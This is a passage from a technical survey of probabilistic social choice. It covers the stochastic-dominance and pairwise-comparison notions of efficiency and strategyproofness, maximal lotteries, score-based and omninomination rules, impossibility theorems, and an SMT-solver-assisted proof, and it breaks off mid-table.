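The ratings for efficiency are almost the reverse. A lottery is efficient under a given comparison if no other lottery is at least as good for every voter and strictly better for at least one. A comparison that ranks more lotteries allows more such improvements, so PC-efficiency is stronger than SD-efficiency, which is stronger than ex post efficiency.

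Maximum Borda is SD-efficient because the points on a ballot form a utility function consistent with the voter's ranking. A lottery that improved on the rule's choice by SD would have a higher expected Borda score, but the rule already maximizes that score. Maximal lotteries are PC-efficient because, by definition, no other lottery is more likely to give a randomly drawn voter a better winner than a worse one. An improvement by PC would have to be such a lottery, so none exists.

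Uniform random dictatorship fails PC-efficiency. In an example from Brandt and colleagues, three voters rank a, b, c, one ranks b, a, c and one ranks c, a, b. The rule picks a with probability 3/5, and b and c with probability 1/5 each. The first three voters would prefer getting a for certain. The other two are indifferent under PC, because the lottery gives each of them a 1/5 chance of something better than a and a 1/5 chance of something worse.

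Brandt's ratings of randomness are informal, and he notes that nobody had formally analysed how much these rules randomize. He illustrates the ratings with the conditions under which each rule elects one alternative with certainty. With three or more alternatives, proportional Borda never does, and random dictatorship does so only if all voters agree on a favourite. Maximal lotteries do so only if some alternative loses no majority comparison. Most political elections for which there is evidence have a Condorcet winner, so maximal lotteries might rarely randomize in such elections.

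Maximal lotteries do best on Brandt's other criteria. One, *population-consistency*, requires that if two separate electorates produce the same lottery, the combined electorate produces it too. Another, *cloning-consistency*, requires that adding variants of one alternative leave the probabilities of the others unchanged. When ballots have no ties and some mild technical conditions hold, maximal lotteries are the only anonymous, Condorcet-consistent PSCF with both properties. They also satisfy *PC-participation*, which means that no voter gains under PC by abstaining, so a voter who can gain by lying may still have no reason to abstain.

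### Set-monotonicity

Many familiar rules fail deterministic dominance, although it may seem too weak a requirement to be interesting. A rule that draws the winner by lot from the alternatives with the most first places fails even DD′, and so does one that draws from those with the highest Copeland score.

Brandt (2010), in *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness*, proves that every set-monotonic rule meets DD when ballots have no ties. A rule is *set-monotonic* if the *support* of its lottery, the set of alternatives with positive probability, stays the same whenever an alternative outside it moves down a ballot. Brandt works with rules that return sets of winners, which voters compare by DD, but the argument carries over to supports.

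Suppose a lie changes the support from S to T, and DD ranks T above S. Let w be the member of T that the voter truly likes least. Then every member of T is w or something better, and every member of S is w or something worse. Let a third ballot list first w and everything the voter prefers to w, in the order of the false ballot, and then everything worse than w, in the true order.

We can reach this ballot from the honest one by rearranging only w and the alternatives above it. Of these, only w can be in S, and w starts at the bottom of the group, so it can only move up. Every swap therefore lowers an alternative outside S, and the support stays S.

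We can also reach the third ballot from the false one by moving the alternatives worse than w to the bottom and putting them in their true order. None of them belongs to T, so the support stays T. But the same ballot cannot produce two different supports, so no such lie exists. The proof extends to groups of voters who lie together.

With an odd number of voters and no ties, maximal lotteries are set-monotonic. Let p be the maximal lottery and let y have probability 0. If y moves down past x on a ballot, p's expected margin against y rises or stays the same. Its expected margins against all other alternatives stay the same, because M(y, x) has weight p(y) = 0. So p is still the only maximal lottery.

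The Condorcet rule is also set-monotonic. So are the rule that draws from all alternatives that at least one voter ranks first and the one that draws from the *top cycle*, the smallest set whose members all beat every alternative outside it by a majority.

When ballots may contain ties, set-monotonicity guarantees only DD′, so the table gives two levels for maximal lotteries. Aziz, Brandt and Brill (2013) strengthen this guarantee slightly in *On the Tradeoff between Economic Efficiency and Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*. They show that a suitable choice among the maximal lotteries also rules out gains under a *sure-thing* comparison, which disregards the part that two lotteries have in common. For a voter who prefers a to b, b to c and c to d, this comparison ranks an equal chance of a, b or c above an equal chance of b, c or d, although DD cannot compare them.

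DD is still a very weak requirement. Brandt points out that a rule meets it automatically if it always returns so many alternatives that no two of its outcomes are comparable. For example, with four alternatives, a rule that gives a 97% chance to the one with the lowest Borda score and 1% to each of the others meets DD, even though voters would have strong reason to reverse their rankings.

### Three answers about pairwise comparison

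Brandt ended his survey with six open questions, three of them about ballots without ties. He asked whether a Condorcet-consistent rule can be PC-strategyproof and whether a PC-efficient rule can be strategyproof under PC, SD or BD. He also asked whether a PC-efficient rule can satisfy *very strong PC-participation*, which requires voting to make every voter strictly better off unless their favourite is already certain to win.

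Brandt and colleagues, whose work *Games and Economic Behavior* published in 2023, gave three negative answers, all for ballots without ties:

- No Condorcet-consistent PSCF is PC-strategyproof if there are at least four alternatives and an odd number of voters, at least five.
- No anonymous and neutral PSCF is both PC-efficient and PC-strategyproof if there are at least four alternatives and at least three voters, except possibly with exactly four or six voters.
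- No anonymous and neutral PSCF satisfies both PC-efficiency and very strong PC-participation if there are at least four alternatives.

The proof about Condorcet-consistency starts with a profile that has no Condorcet winner but in which a change to a single ballot can make a, b or d the Condorcet winner. Let p be the lottery for this profile and r the total probability of all alternatives other than a, b and d. Comparing a lottery with a certain winner under PC is easy, since only the chances of something better and of something worse matter. Strategyproofness between the profile and each of its three neighbours gives

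p(a) ≤ p(d) + r, p(d) + r ≤ p(b), and p(b) + r ≤ p(a).

Together, these inequalities give p(b) + r ≤ p(a) ≤ p(d) + r ≤ p(b). So r is 0, and a, b and d each have probability 1/3. The same method shows that in another profile a, b and c must each have probability 1/3. The two profiles differ only in one voter's ballot, and that voter truly prefers d to c. By lying, the voter swaps a 1/3 chance of c for a 1/3 chance of d, which is a gain even under SD.

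This proof uses only two conditions: weak SD-strategyproofness, and strategyproofness under those PC comparisons in which one of the lotteries elects an alternative with certainty. The Condorcet rule satisfies the first, and maximal lotteries satisfy the second if we choose suitably among them when there are several. A Condorcet-consistent rule can therefore satisfy either condition but not both.

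An example with eight voters illustrates the conflict between efficiency and strategyproofness. One voter ranks a, b, c, one ranks a, c, b, three rank b, a, c and three rank c, a, b, with any other alternatives below in a fixed order. Exchanging b and c changes only who casts which ballot, so b and c must have the same probability. If that probability were positive, electing a for certain would be better for the two voters who rank it first and no worse, under PC, for the other six. PC-efficiency therefore requires a to win for certain. If the three b, a, c voters move a to the top, a must still win for certain, since otherwise each could gain by changing back. Similar steps show that the rule must elect any alternative that more than half of the voters rank first. Brandt and colleagues prove separately that no PC-efficient and PC-strategyproof rule can do this.

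Uniform random dictatorship is anonymous, neutral, SD-efficient and strongly SD-strategyproof when there are no ties. Replacing SD with PC weakens the strategyproofness requirement but strengthens the efficiency requirement, and the stronger efficiency requirement is enough to make the four properties incompatible.

The participation theorem has the shortest proof. Ten voters choose among a, b, c and d. Six rank a first, each with a different order of the rest. Two rank b first and a second, and two rank c first and a second. Each of these pairs includes both orders of the remaining two alternatives. As before, symmetry and efficiency imply that a wins for certain. An eleventh voter, who ranks d, a, b, c, must gain by voting, so d must now have more probability than b and c together. A twelfth voter ranks d, a, c, b. This ballot makes b, c and d interchangeable, and efficiency again requires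 that a win for certain. But the twelfth voter prefers the previous lottery, because it was more likely to elect d, which this voter ranks above a, than to elect b or c, which this voter ranks below a.

With three alternatives, all three combinations are possible. If the number of voters is odd, the Condorcet rule is anonymous, neutral, PC-efficient and PC-strategyproof. For even numbers of voters, Brandt and colleagues extend the rule to profiles with majority ties. For example, if only one alternative loses no majority comparison, but it ties at least one, the extended rule gives it probability 3/5. They also construct a modified random dictatorship that satisfies both PC-efficiency and very strong participation.

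Aziz and colleagues had asked whether one can always reach a PC-efficient lottery through a series of changes that each make some voter better off and none worse off. Brandt and colleagues show that the answer is no, using a profile with eight voters and five alternatives. Starting from an even chance of a or b, every such series leads towards c for certain, then towards an even chance of d or e, and then back to a or b.

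### Questions that remain

The three theorems do not completely settle Brandt's question about efficiency, because a PC-efficient rule might still be strategyproof under weak SD or BD. They also do not show that all the assumptions are necessary. Brandt and colleagues conjecture that their efficiency and strategyproofness theorem holds without neutrality. They leave open whether anonymity could be replaced by the weaker assumption that there is no dictator, and whether the participation theorem needs either assumption. For even numbers of voters, they prove the Condorcet theorem only when there are at least ten voters and the lottery stays the same if every voter is replaced with the same number of identical copies.

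Brandt's other three questions concern ballots with ties, which these theorems do not cover. He asked whether an SD-efficient rule can satisfy very strong SD-participation, and whether one can be strategyproof under DD or BD. He also asked whether three impossibility theorems for such ballots hold without neutrality. One of them is that no anonymous and neutral rule is both SD-efficient and weakly SD-strategyproof when there are at least four voters and four alternatives. Brandt and Lederer found a much shorter proof of it in 2024, but that proof also assumes neutrality.

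## Rules that meet only the weak condition

None of the four rules in Brandt's table meets only the weak stochastic dominance (SD) condition. The Condorcet rule does when ballots have no ties, but for a long time researchers knew of few other examples. Brandt and Lederer found a large family of such rules for ballots without ties, which they call *score-based* rules. They also proved limits on what a weakly SD-strategyproof rule can achieve.

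### Score-based rules

A score-based rule gives each alternative a score of at least zero and elects it with probability proportional to that score. The scores may depend on the whole profile, but they must satisfy three requirements whenever a voter lifts an alternative y past its neighbour x:

- *Localizedness*: the scores of all other alternatives stay the same.
- *Monotonicity*: the score of y does not fall.
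- *Balancedness*: if the score of y stays the same, so does the score of x.

The voter could also make the reverse swap, so the score of x cannot rise, and either both scores change or neither does. But the amount x loses may differ from the amount y gains.

Under Gibbard's condition, a swap moves probability from x to y, so x loses exactly what y gains. Every strongly strategyproof rule is therefore score-based, with the probabilities as scores. Brandt and Lederer's requirements are looser because they allow the total score to change, which affects the probability of every alternative.

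The number of first places, the Borda score and the Copeland score all satisfy the three requirements. Used directly, they give uniform random dictatorship, proportional Borda and the randomized Copeland rule, which are strongly strategyproof. The requirements still hold if we square the scores, or apply any other strictly increasing function that keeps them at or above zero, because this does not affect whether a score rises, falls or stays the same.

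### Squaring the number of first places

Suppose one of five voters ranks a first, b second and c third, while two others rank b first and two rank c first. If each alternative's probability is proportional to the square of its number of first places, an honest ballot from the first voter gives a, b and c scores of 1, 4 and 4. If this voter puts b first instead, the scores become 0, 9 and 4.

| First choice on the ballot | a | b | c | a or b |
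|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (honest) | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 5/9 |
| b (lie) | 0 | 9/13 | 4/13 | 9/13 |

The lie lowers the chance of a but raises the chance of a or b, so the two lotteries are incomparable. The rule therefore fails the strong condition, but this lie does not violate the weak one. With utilities of 1, t and 0 for a, b and c, the voter gains if t is above 13/29, or about 0.45. Under uniform random dictatorship, the same lie would only move a probability of 1/5 from a to b, so the voter would never gain from it.

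A small change to the scores shows why balancedness matters. Let each alternative's score be its number of first places minus one, or zero if it has none. In the same profile, the scores under honest voting are 0, 1 and 1, so b and c each win with probability 1/2. If the supporter of a votes for b, the scores become 0, 2 and 1, and b wins with probability 2/3. This voter's new lottery strictly dominates the one from honest voting. The scores violate balancedness because b's score rises while a's stays at zero. The voter loses nothing by abandoning a, since a had no chance of winning.

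### Why no lie gives a dominating lottery

Suppose a voter's true ranking is x₁, x₂, …, xₘ and, for now, that all scores are positive and finite. As in the proof of Gibbard's Lemma 2, we turn the honest ballot into the false one by swapping adjacent alternatives, where each swap moves an alternative above one that the voter truly prefers. Brandt and Lederer distinguish three cases, depending on how the false ballot changes the total score.

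No step lifts the voter's favourite, x₁, so its score cannot rise. Its probability is its score divided by the total. If the total rises, that probability falls, so the new lottery cannot dominate the honest one.

If the total falls, xₘ, the voter's least favourite alternative, gets a larger share of it, because no step lowers xₘ and so its score cannot fall. The voter's top m − 1 alternatives therefore together lose probability, so again the new lottery cannot dominate.

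*The total stays the same.* If no score changes, the lottery doesn't change either. Otherwise, let x be the highest-ranked alternative whose score differs between the honest and the false ballot. We need to show that the lie lowers x's score.

The score of x₁ can only fall during the swaps, so if it is the same at the end as at the start, it never changed. Balancedness then implies that a step lifting x₂ past x₁ also leaves the score of x₂ unchanged, so the score of x₂ can only fall too. We repeat this argument down the ranking until we reach x, whose score must have fallen. The alternatives above x keep their probabilities and the probability of x falls, so the running total at x is lower after the lie.

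Scores of zero require an extra step. When the total rises, for example, we look at the highest-ranked alternative with a positive score on the honest ballot. Balancedness ensures that alternatives above it keep their scores of zero and that its own score does not rise. Its probability therefore falls, while every better alternative still has probability zero.

### Condorcet winners and infinite scores

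Brandt and Lederer also allow one alternative at a time to have an infinite score, in which case it wins for certain. Balancedness then has exceptions that let an alternative gain or lose an infinite score while the alternative it is swapped with keeps a positive score. The Condorcet rule fits this definition because it gives a Condorcet winner an infinite score and every other alternative a score of 1.

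The proof for infinite scores is similar. A lie cannot give the voter's favourite an infinite score, because the lie never raises the favourite. If another alternative gains an infinite score, the favourite's probability falls to zero. A lie also cannot take an infinite score away from the voter's least favourite. If another alternative loses its infinite score, the least favourite's probability rises above zero. If one alternative wins for certain on the honest ballot and a different one wins for certain after the lie, the voter always prefers the honest ballot's winner.

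We can improve on the Condorcet rule by using a less even lottery when there is no Condorcet winner. For example, a rule can give a Condorcet winner an infinite score and every other alternative its Copeland score raised to some power k. This rule is also Condorcet-consistent and weakly SD-strategyproof. Brandt and colleagues note that no strongly strategyproof rule is Condorcet-consistent.

The same rule can come as close as we like to ex post efficiency. If every voter prefers x to y, then x does at least as well as y against every third alternative and also beats y, so x's Copeland score is higher by at least 1. With ten alternatives, the score of y is at most 8/9 of the score of x. For k = 40, this makes y less than 1% as likely to win as x. Because y can still win, the rule is not quite ex post efficient.

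Full ex post efficiency is easy to achieve with scores based on first places. A dominated alternative has no first places, so it has no chance of winning if the rule gives such alternatives a score of zero. The squared rule does this, but it is not Condorcet-consistent, since a Condorcet winner may also have no first places.

### Approaching rules that elect the highest scorer

Raising scores to a higher power gives the highest scorer a larger share of the probability. In the running profile, where three voters rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a, the highest scorer wins with these probabilities:

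| Score | Highest scorer | Power 1 | Power 2 | Power 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First places | a | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Copeland | a | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.999 |
| Borda | b | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.82 |

As the power grows, these rules elect a unique highest scorer with probability approaching 1. Procaccia showed that strongly strategyproof rules cannot do this. Suppose again that one of 100 alternatives has 10% of the first places and the others share the rest equally. Uniform random dictatorship elects the leader with probability 10%. Making the probabilities proportional to the square of the number of first places raises this to 55%, and using the cube raises it to 93%.

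Raising the power makes the approximation closer, but Brandt and Lederer point out that it also lets voters with a wider range of utility functions gain from lying. In the profile with one supporter of a and two each of b and c, a's supporter gains by voting for b if t is above 0.45 with squares, 0.20 with cubes and about 0.001 with tenth powers.

When the power is very high, the weak condition guarantees almost nothing. Suppose the rule raises Borda scores to the 100th power, and one of the three voters with the ranking a, b, c in the running profile reports a, c, b. The honest Borda scores are 6, 7 and 2, so b is almost certain to win. The lie changes them to 6, 6 and 3, so a and b each win with a probability of almost exactly 1/2. This is almost the same outcome as under maximum Borda, where the lie strictly dominated the truth. The lotteries are incomparable here only because the lie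 raises the chance of c from less than 10⁻⁵⁴ to about 4 × 10⁻³¹. Honesty is better only for a voter who values getting b instead of c over 10³⁰ times as much as getting a instead of b.

### Rules that use only first choices

Brandt and Lederer prove that a rule based only on voters' first choices is weakly SD-strategyproof if and only if every lie that changes the lottery strictly lowers the probability of the voter's true favourite.

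If a lie lowers the probability of the voter's favourite, the new lottery cannot dominate the honest one. Conversely, suppose a voter whose favourite is x can change the lottery by lying without lowering the probability of x. The rule does not depend on how the voter orders the other alternatives, so the same lie has the same effect for a voter who ranks x first, then the other alternatives whose probability does not fall, and then those whose probability falls. For this voter, the lie moves probability only upwards in the ranking, so the new lottery strictly dominates the honest one.

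The *omninomination rule* draws with equal probability from all alternatives that at least one voter ranks first. A voter who ranks another alternative above their favourite either removes the favourite from the draw, adds another alternative to it, or leaves it unchanged. The favourite's probability falls in the first two cases, so the rule meets the weak condition.

The rule does not meet the strong condition. Suppose two of three voters rank a first and the third ranks c first, so a and c each have a 1/2 chance. If one of the first two has the ranking a, b, c but votes for b, each alternative has a 1/3 chance. The chance of a falls from 1/2 to 1/3, but the chance of a or b rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The voter gains by lying if their utility for b is above the average of their utilities for a and c.

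This example also shows that the omninomination rule is not score-based. The lie swaps only a and b, so localizedness would require c's score to stay the same. Since a and c are equally likely before and after the lie, a's score would also have to stay the same. But b's score rises from zero, which violates balancedness. Score-based rules are therefore not the only weakly SD-strategyproof rules.

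The omninomination rule is an *even-chance* PSCF, meaning that it always gives equal probability to every member of some set of alternatives. Brandt and Lederer find all the rules that are even-chance, anonymous, neutral and weakly SD-strategyproof and that depend only on first choices. They call them *parameterized omninomination rules*. Each has two fixed numbers: T, which lies between the smallest possible majority and n + 1, and L, which lies between 0 and m − 1. The rule works as follows:

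- If at least T voters rank the same alternative first, it wins for certain.
- Otherwise, if at most L different alternatives have first places, the rule draws evenly from those alternatives.
- Otherwise, it draws evenly from all m alternatives.

If T = n + 1, the first step never applies, since no alternative can have more than n first places. The rule is then the ordinary omninomination rule if L = m − 1, and a uniform draw that ignores the ballots if L = 0.

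A lie that reaches either threshold does not help the voter, because it leaves their favourite with no chance of winning. Voters cannot give their favourite more first places by lying, so a lie that lifts an alternative to T first places makes some other alternative win. A lie can reduce the number of alternatives with first places to L only by taking away the favourite's only first place, which removes it from the draw. The common rule that draws from the alternatives with the *most* first places fails the weak condition. In the profile with first-place counts of 1, 2 and 2, a has no chance of winning, so its supporter loses nothing by breaking the tie in favour of b.

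The parameterized omninomination rule that randomizes least sets T to the smallest majority and L to m − 1. It elects any alternative that more than half of the voters rank first, and otherwise picks with equal probability among all alternatives that at least one voter ranks first. Like every rule that uses only first choices, it can fail to elect a Condorcet winner that few or no voters rank first.

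### Even-chance rules cannot have everything

Even-chance lotteries are easy to understand and carry out. But Brandt and Lederer prove that, with at least five alternatives and an odd number of voters, also at least five, no even-chance rule can be weakly SD-strategyproof, Condorcet-consistent and ex post efficient at the same time.

Even-chance rules can combine any two of weak SD-strategyproofness, ex post efficiency and Condorcet-consistency. The omninomination rule is weakly SD-strategyproof and ex post efficient, and the Condorcet rule is weakly SD-strategyproof and Condorcet-consistent. An even draw from the *uncovered set* is Condorcet-consistent and ex post efficient. With an odd number of voters, this set excludes an alternative x if some other alternative beats both x and everything that x beats.

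The proof first shows that, with an odd number of voters, a weakly SD-strategyproof and Condorcet-consistent rule can elect an alternative for certain only if it is the Condorcet winner. Suppose the rule elects x for certain although a majority prefers y to x. Choose a bare majority of voters who prefer y to x, and let the other voters change their rankings one by one to put x first and y second. After each change x must still win for certain, since otherwise the voter who has just put x first could gain by changing back. Then let one member of the majority put y first. This makes y the Condorcet winner, so y wins for certain, and that voter gains by lying. This step does not need the even-chance assumption.

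A second step shows that an even-chance rule with all three properties never draws from exactly two alternatives when the number of voters is odd. With five voters, the contradiction then comes from this profile:

- Voter 1 ranks b, e, d, c, a.
- Voter 2 ranks a, b, c, e, d.
- Voter 3 ranks e, d, c, a, b.
- Voter 4 ranks b, c, a, e, d.
- Voter 5 ranks e, d, a, b, c.

There is no Condorcet winner, so the rule must draw from at least three alternatives. It must exclude d, which every voter ranks below e. Brandt and Lederer rule out each possible set of three. For example, if the rule drew from b, c and e, voter 2 could make b the Condorcet winner by ranking it first. Voter 2 would gain from this, because they prefer b to both c and e.

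The rule must therefore draw from a, b, c and e. If voter 3 reports d, a, e, b, c instead, every voter ranks c below b, and similar steps show that the rule must draw from a, b, d and e. The lie replaces a 1/4 chance of c with a 1/4 chance of d, which voter 3 prefers.

Five is the smallest possible number of both voters and alternatives. With at most four voters, an even-chance rule can have all three properties by electing the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise drawing evenly from the first choices. With at most four alternatives, a rule can also have all three by electing the Condorcet winner if there is one. If there is none and two alternatives each have exactly half of the first places, the rule draws evenly from those two. In all other cases, it draws evenly from the alternatives that no other alternative dominates.

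Brandt and Lederer prove a slightly weaker theorem for even numbers of voters, starting at eight. It assumes that the rule elects an alternative with certainty only when that alternative is the Condorcet winner.

### Rules based on majority margins

A rule is *pairwise* if its lottery depends only on the majority margins M(x, y). Most Condorcet-consistent rules are pairwise, and so are maximal lotteries. Brandt and Lederer's second impossibility theorem shows that, with at least five alternatives, no pairwise and neutral rule that covers electorates of every size is both weakly SD-strategyproof and ex post efficient. The theorem doesn't assume that the rule is Condorcet-consistent or even-chance.

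The proof begins by showing that moving an alternative with probability 0 down a ballot cannot change the lottery. Suppose x has probability 0, and lifting y past x on some ballot does change the lottery. Adding two voters with exactly opposite rankings does not affect the lottery, because they cancel out in every majority margin. Let the first added voter rank the other alternatives that do not lose probability from the swap first, then x, then y, then the others that do lose probability. If this voter swapped x and y on their own ballot, the margins would change exactly as in the original swap. Since x had probability 0 and could not lose any, the voter would get a lottery that strictly dominates the old one, which the weak condition forbids.

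The rest of the proof needs only three voters and a few profiles:

| Profile | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, e, d, c | b, c, e, d, a | e, d, c, a, b |
| 2 | a, b, e, d, c | b, c, e, d, a | d, e, a, b, c |
| 3 | a, b, e, c, d | b, c, e, a, d | e, c, a, b, d |
| 4 | a, b, e, c, d | b, c, e, a, d | e, a, c, b, d |
| 5 | a, b, e, c, d | b, c, a, e, d | e, c, a, b, d |

In profile 1, every voter prefers e to d, so ex post efficiency requires d to have probability 0. Moving d to the bottom of every ballot produces profile 3, so the two profiles have the same lottery.

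In profile 2, every voter prefers b to c, so c has probability 0 and we can move it to the bottom of every ballot. The resulting margins are those of profile 3 with c and d exchanged. By neutrality, profile 2 has the same lottery as profile 1, except that d has the probability that c had. Only voter 3's ballot differs between these two profiles, and in profile 1 this voter truly prefers d to c. If c had positive probability in profile 1, voter 3 could gain by submitting the ballot from profile 2. So c must have probability 0 in profile 1, and also in profile 3.

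Profile 4 is profile 3 with c moved below a on voter 3's ballot. In profile 4, a beats b, b beats e and e beats a, each by one vote. All three beat c by one vote and d by three. Neutrality therefore gives each of them probability 1/3, the same lottery as in profile 3.

Profile 5 differs from profile 3 only because voter 2 has swapped e and a. Its margins are those of profile 3 with a renamed c, b renamed a, e renamed b and c renamed e, so the lottery must give 1/3 each to a, b and c. Voter 2, whose true ranking is b, c, e, a, d, has exchanged a 1/3 chance of e for a 1/3 chance of c. This is a strict gain under stochastic dominance, so no such rule exists. The argument still holds with more alternatives at the bottom of every ballot, and adding pairs of voters with opposite rankings extends it to every larger odd number of voters.

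Rules based on powers of Copeland scores only come close to ex post efficiency because they are pairwise, neutral and weakly SD-strategyproof, and the theorem implies that any such rule must sometimes elect a dominated alternative. The theorem does not apply to rules based on first places, because they are not pairwise. Two voters with opposite rankings cancel out in the majority margins but still add two first places.

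### Is the even-chance assumption necessary?

Brandt and Lederer conjecture that no weakly SD-strategyproof rule is both Condorcet-consistent and ex post efficient, even if it can use unequal probabilities. With at least five alternatives and an odd number of voters no smaller than five, any counterexample would have to use unequal probabilities at some profile. A counterexample that was neutral and covered electorates of every size would also have to depend on more than the majority margins.

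The conjecture looks hard to prove because score-based rules come so close to violating it. A natural candidate for a counterexample elects any Condorcet winner and otherwise uses powers of Copeland scores, but gives every dominated alternative a score of zero. This rule violates balancedness because, if one voter lifts y above x, the only alternative that dominated y, then y's score can jump from zero while x still beats y by a large majority and keeps its score. The general proof for score-based rules therefore does not apply.

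In slides for a February 2025 talk, Brandt and Lederer still listed as an open question whether the even-chance assumption is needed. A related result appears in work that Lederer first published in 2021. It fixes one utility for each place in a ranking and requires only that no voter with those utilities can gain by lying. With at least four alternatives and at least five voters, except for exactly six or eight voters, every Condorcet-consistent rule fails this requirement, whichever utilities we fix. The result does not settle the conjecture, because a lie that raises a voter's expected utility for one utility function may lead to an incomparable lottery, which the weak condition allows. The Condorcet rule, for instance, fails Lederer's requirement in all these cases but meets the weak condition.

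## Ballots with ties

For their weakly SD-strategyproof rules, Brandt and Lederer assume that voters rank the alternatives without ties. Allowing ties makes the weak condition much harder to meet, because stochastic dominance can then compare more pairs of lotteries. For example, a voter who likes a and b equally and c least, written {a, b}, c, cares only about the chance of c, so every pair of lotteries is comparable. Any lie that helps this voter under one utility function consistent with these preferences therefore helps under all of them.

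The Condorcet rule, for example, no longer meets the weak condition. Suppose one voter ranks a, b, c, another ranks b, a, c, and a third ranks {a, b}, c. Then a and b tie, so there is no Condorcet winner and each alternative has a 1/3 chance of winning. If the third voter reports a, b, c instead, a wins for certain. The third voter is strictly better off because the lie removes the 1/3 chance of c.

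### Why Gibbard's theorem needs strict rankings

Gibbard's theorem, that every strongly strategyproof rule is a mixture of unilateral and duple rules, also fails when ballots may contain ties. Gibbard's counterexample is a *serial dictatorship*. A fixed dictator narrows the alternatives to his or her favourites, a "prime henchman" picks his or her favourites from those, and a fixed list breaks any tie that remains. The rule is strongly strategyproof because neither voter can gain by lying and no other voter affects the outcome.

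With three or more alternatives, this rule is not a mixture of the kind the theorem describes. The rule always elects one of the dictator's favourites. A duple part would sometimes elect one of its two alternatives when the dictator prefers a third to both. A unilateral part that followed anyone else's ballot would sometimes elect an alternative that is not among the dictator's favourites. The mixture could therefore depend only on the dictator's ballot, but this rule also depends on the henchman's ballot whenever the dictator reports a tie at the top.

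The proof fails at the claim that the effect of swapping x and y on one ballot depends only on which other voters prefer x to y. If the henchman swaps x and y, the winner changes when the dictator's ballot is {x, y}, z but not when it is z, {x, y}, although the dictator is indifferent between x and y in both cases. On a ballot without ties, z has to pass x and y one at a time, and the proof measures the effect using whichever of the two is not moving. When x and y are tied, z can pass both at once.

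Part of the theorem still holds when ballots can contain ties, because any strongly strategyproof rule must coincide with a mixture of unilateral and duple rules at every profile without ties. Gibbard considers this defect serious enough to reject the whole rule. His corollary about efficiency for all utilities also holds for ballots with ties.

### Random serial dictatorship can leave everyone worse off

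Random serial dictatorship makes serial dictatorship fair by drawing the order of the voters at random. After every voter has narrowed the set of alternatives, the rule draws uniformly from those that remain. It meets the strong condition because voting honestly is a voter's best choice in every order. It is also ex post efficient.

On ballots without ties, the rule is the same as uniform random dictatorship, which is SD-efficient because every alternative with a positive probability is some voter's only favourite. A lottery that dominates the rule's lottery for every voter must therefore give each of these alternatives at least as much probability. The probabilities in each lottery add up to 1, so the two lotteries are identical.

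This argument fails when voters have several favourites. Consider four voters:

- Voter 1 ranks {a, c}, b, d.
- Voter 2 ranks {a, d}, b, c.
- Voter 3 ranks {b, c}, a, d.
- Voter 4 ranks {b, d}, a, c.

If voter 1 goes first, a and c remain. Voters 2 and 4 would then choose a, while voter 3 would choose c, so a wins with probability 2/3 and c with probability 1/3. The other three cases are similar:

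| First voter | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Average | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

An even chance of a or b strictly dominates this average for all four voters. Voter 1 has a 1/2 chance of a favourite (a or c) under both lotteries, but the chance of d, voter 1's worst alternative, falls from 1/6 to 0, and the chance of b rises by the same amount. Each of the other voters also keeps a 1/2 chance of a favourite, while a 1/6 chance moves from their worst alternative to their middle one.

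No single order elects a dominated alternative, so the inefficiency comes only from averaging over the orders. Voters 1 and 3 have c among their favourites and rank d last, while voters 2 and 4 have d among their favourites and rank c last. Each voter would give up the chance of getting the one they like to remove the chance of getting the one they rank last.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin first noticed this problem when studying the assignment of objects. Their example has 24 alternatives when translated into voting. Aziz and colleagues found a smaller example with four voters and four alternatives, and proved that random serial dictatorship is SD-efficient with three or fewer alternatives.

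### No fair rule avoids the problem

Any anonymous, neutral and SD-efficient rule must return the even lottery between a and b in this example. If we swap a with b and c with d, we get the same four ballots, cast by different voters. So a and b have equal probability, and so do c and d. If c and d had positive probability, shifting it to a and b would help everyone.

Brandl and colleagues proved that with at least four voters and at least four alternatives, no anonymous and neutral PSCF is both SD-efficient and weakly SD-strategyproof. Correcting random serial dictatorship in this way wherever it is inefficient therefore always gives some voter a reason to lie at some profile. The lie raises the voter's expected utility under every utility function consistent with their ranking.

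Three of the four assumptions are certainly necessary. Random serial dictatorship violates only SD-efficiency, maximal lotteries violate only weak strategyproofness, and a serial dictatorship with a fixed order violates only anonymity. Brandt's survey includes the open question of whether the theorem needs neutrality. The proof uses only a weaker form of neutrality.

### How a solver found the proof

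Aziz and colleagues had suspected that no anonymous rule could combine the two properties, but they could prove this only for rules that depend solely on which alternative wins each majority comparison. Brandl and colleagues used an *SMT solver*, a program that searches for numbers satisfying a set of statements built from inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". Here the numbers are the probabilities the rule assigns to the alternatives at each profile, so if no numbers satisfy all the statements, no such rule exists.

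It is enough to study four voters and four alternatives. We could turn a rule for a larger election into a rule for this smaller one by adding voters who are indifferent between all alternatives and putting the extra alternatives at the bottom of the four original ballots.

SD-efficiency is awkward to state as an inequality because it compares a lottery with infinitely many others. But whether a lottery is SD-efficient depends only on which alternatives have positive probability. In the four-voter example, no SD-efficient lottery gives both c and d positive probability, so the solver receives the constraint "c has probability 0 or d has probability 0". For strategyproofness, it receives a constraint for each lie, requiring that the lie either lowers at least one of the voter's running totals or leaves all of them unchanged.

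There are 75 ways to rank four alternatives when ties are allowed, so four voters can produce 75⁴ = 31,640,625 profiles. Treating profiles as the same if they differ only in the names of voters and alternatives reduces this to 60,865. That was still too many, so Brandl and colleagues started from one profile and added only those that a chain of up to four small lies could reach. Each lie changed a ballot by no more than a swap of two neighbouring alternatives. The solver showed within minutes that the requirements were incompatible on these profiles, although they were compatible when the chains were somewhat shorter.

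The team then reduced the set to 94 statements about 47 profiles. These cannot all be true, but removing any one of them makes the rest compatible. To remove any doubt about the solver or the program that wrote the statements, the team turned the argument into a proof of about 400 lines in Isabelle/HOL. Isabelle checked every step, including the reduction to four voters and four alternatives.

### A proof with 13 profiles

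A person can hardly follow an argument over 47 profiles, but Brandt and Lederer found a proof that needs only 13 and takes less than two pages. The table shows their profiles, with the voters rearranged so that each step of the proof changes one ballot.

| Profile | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | The rule must return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
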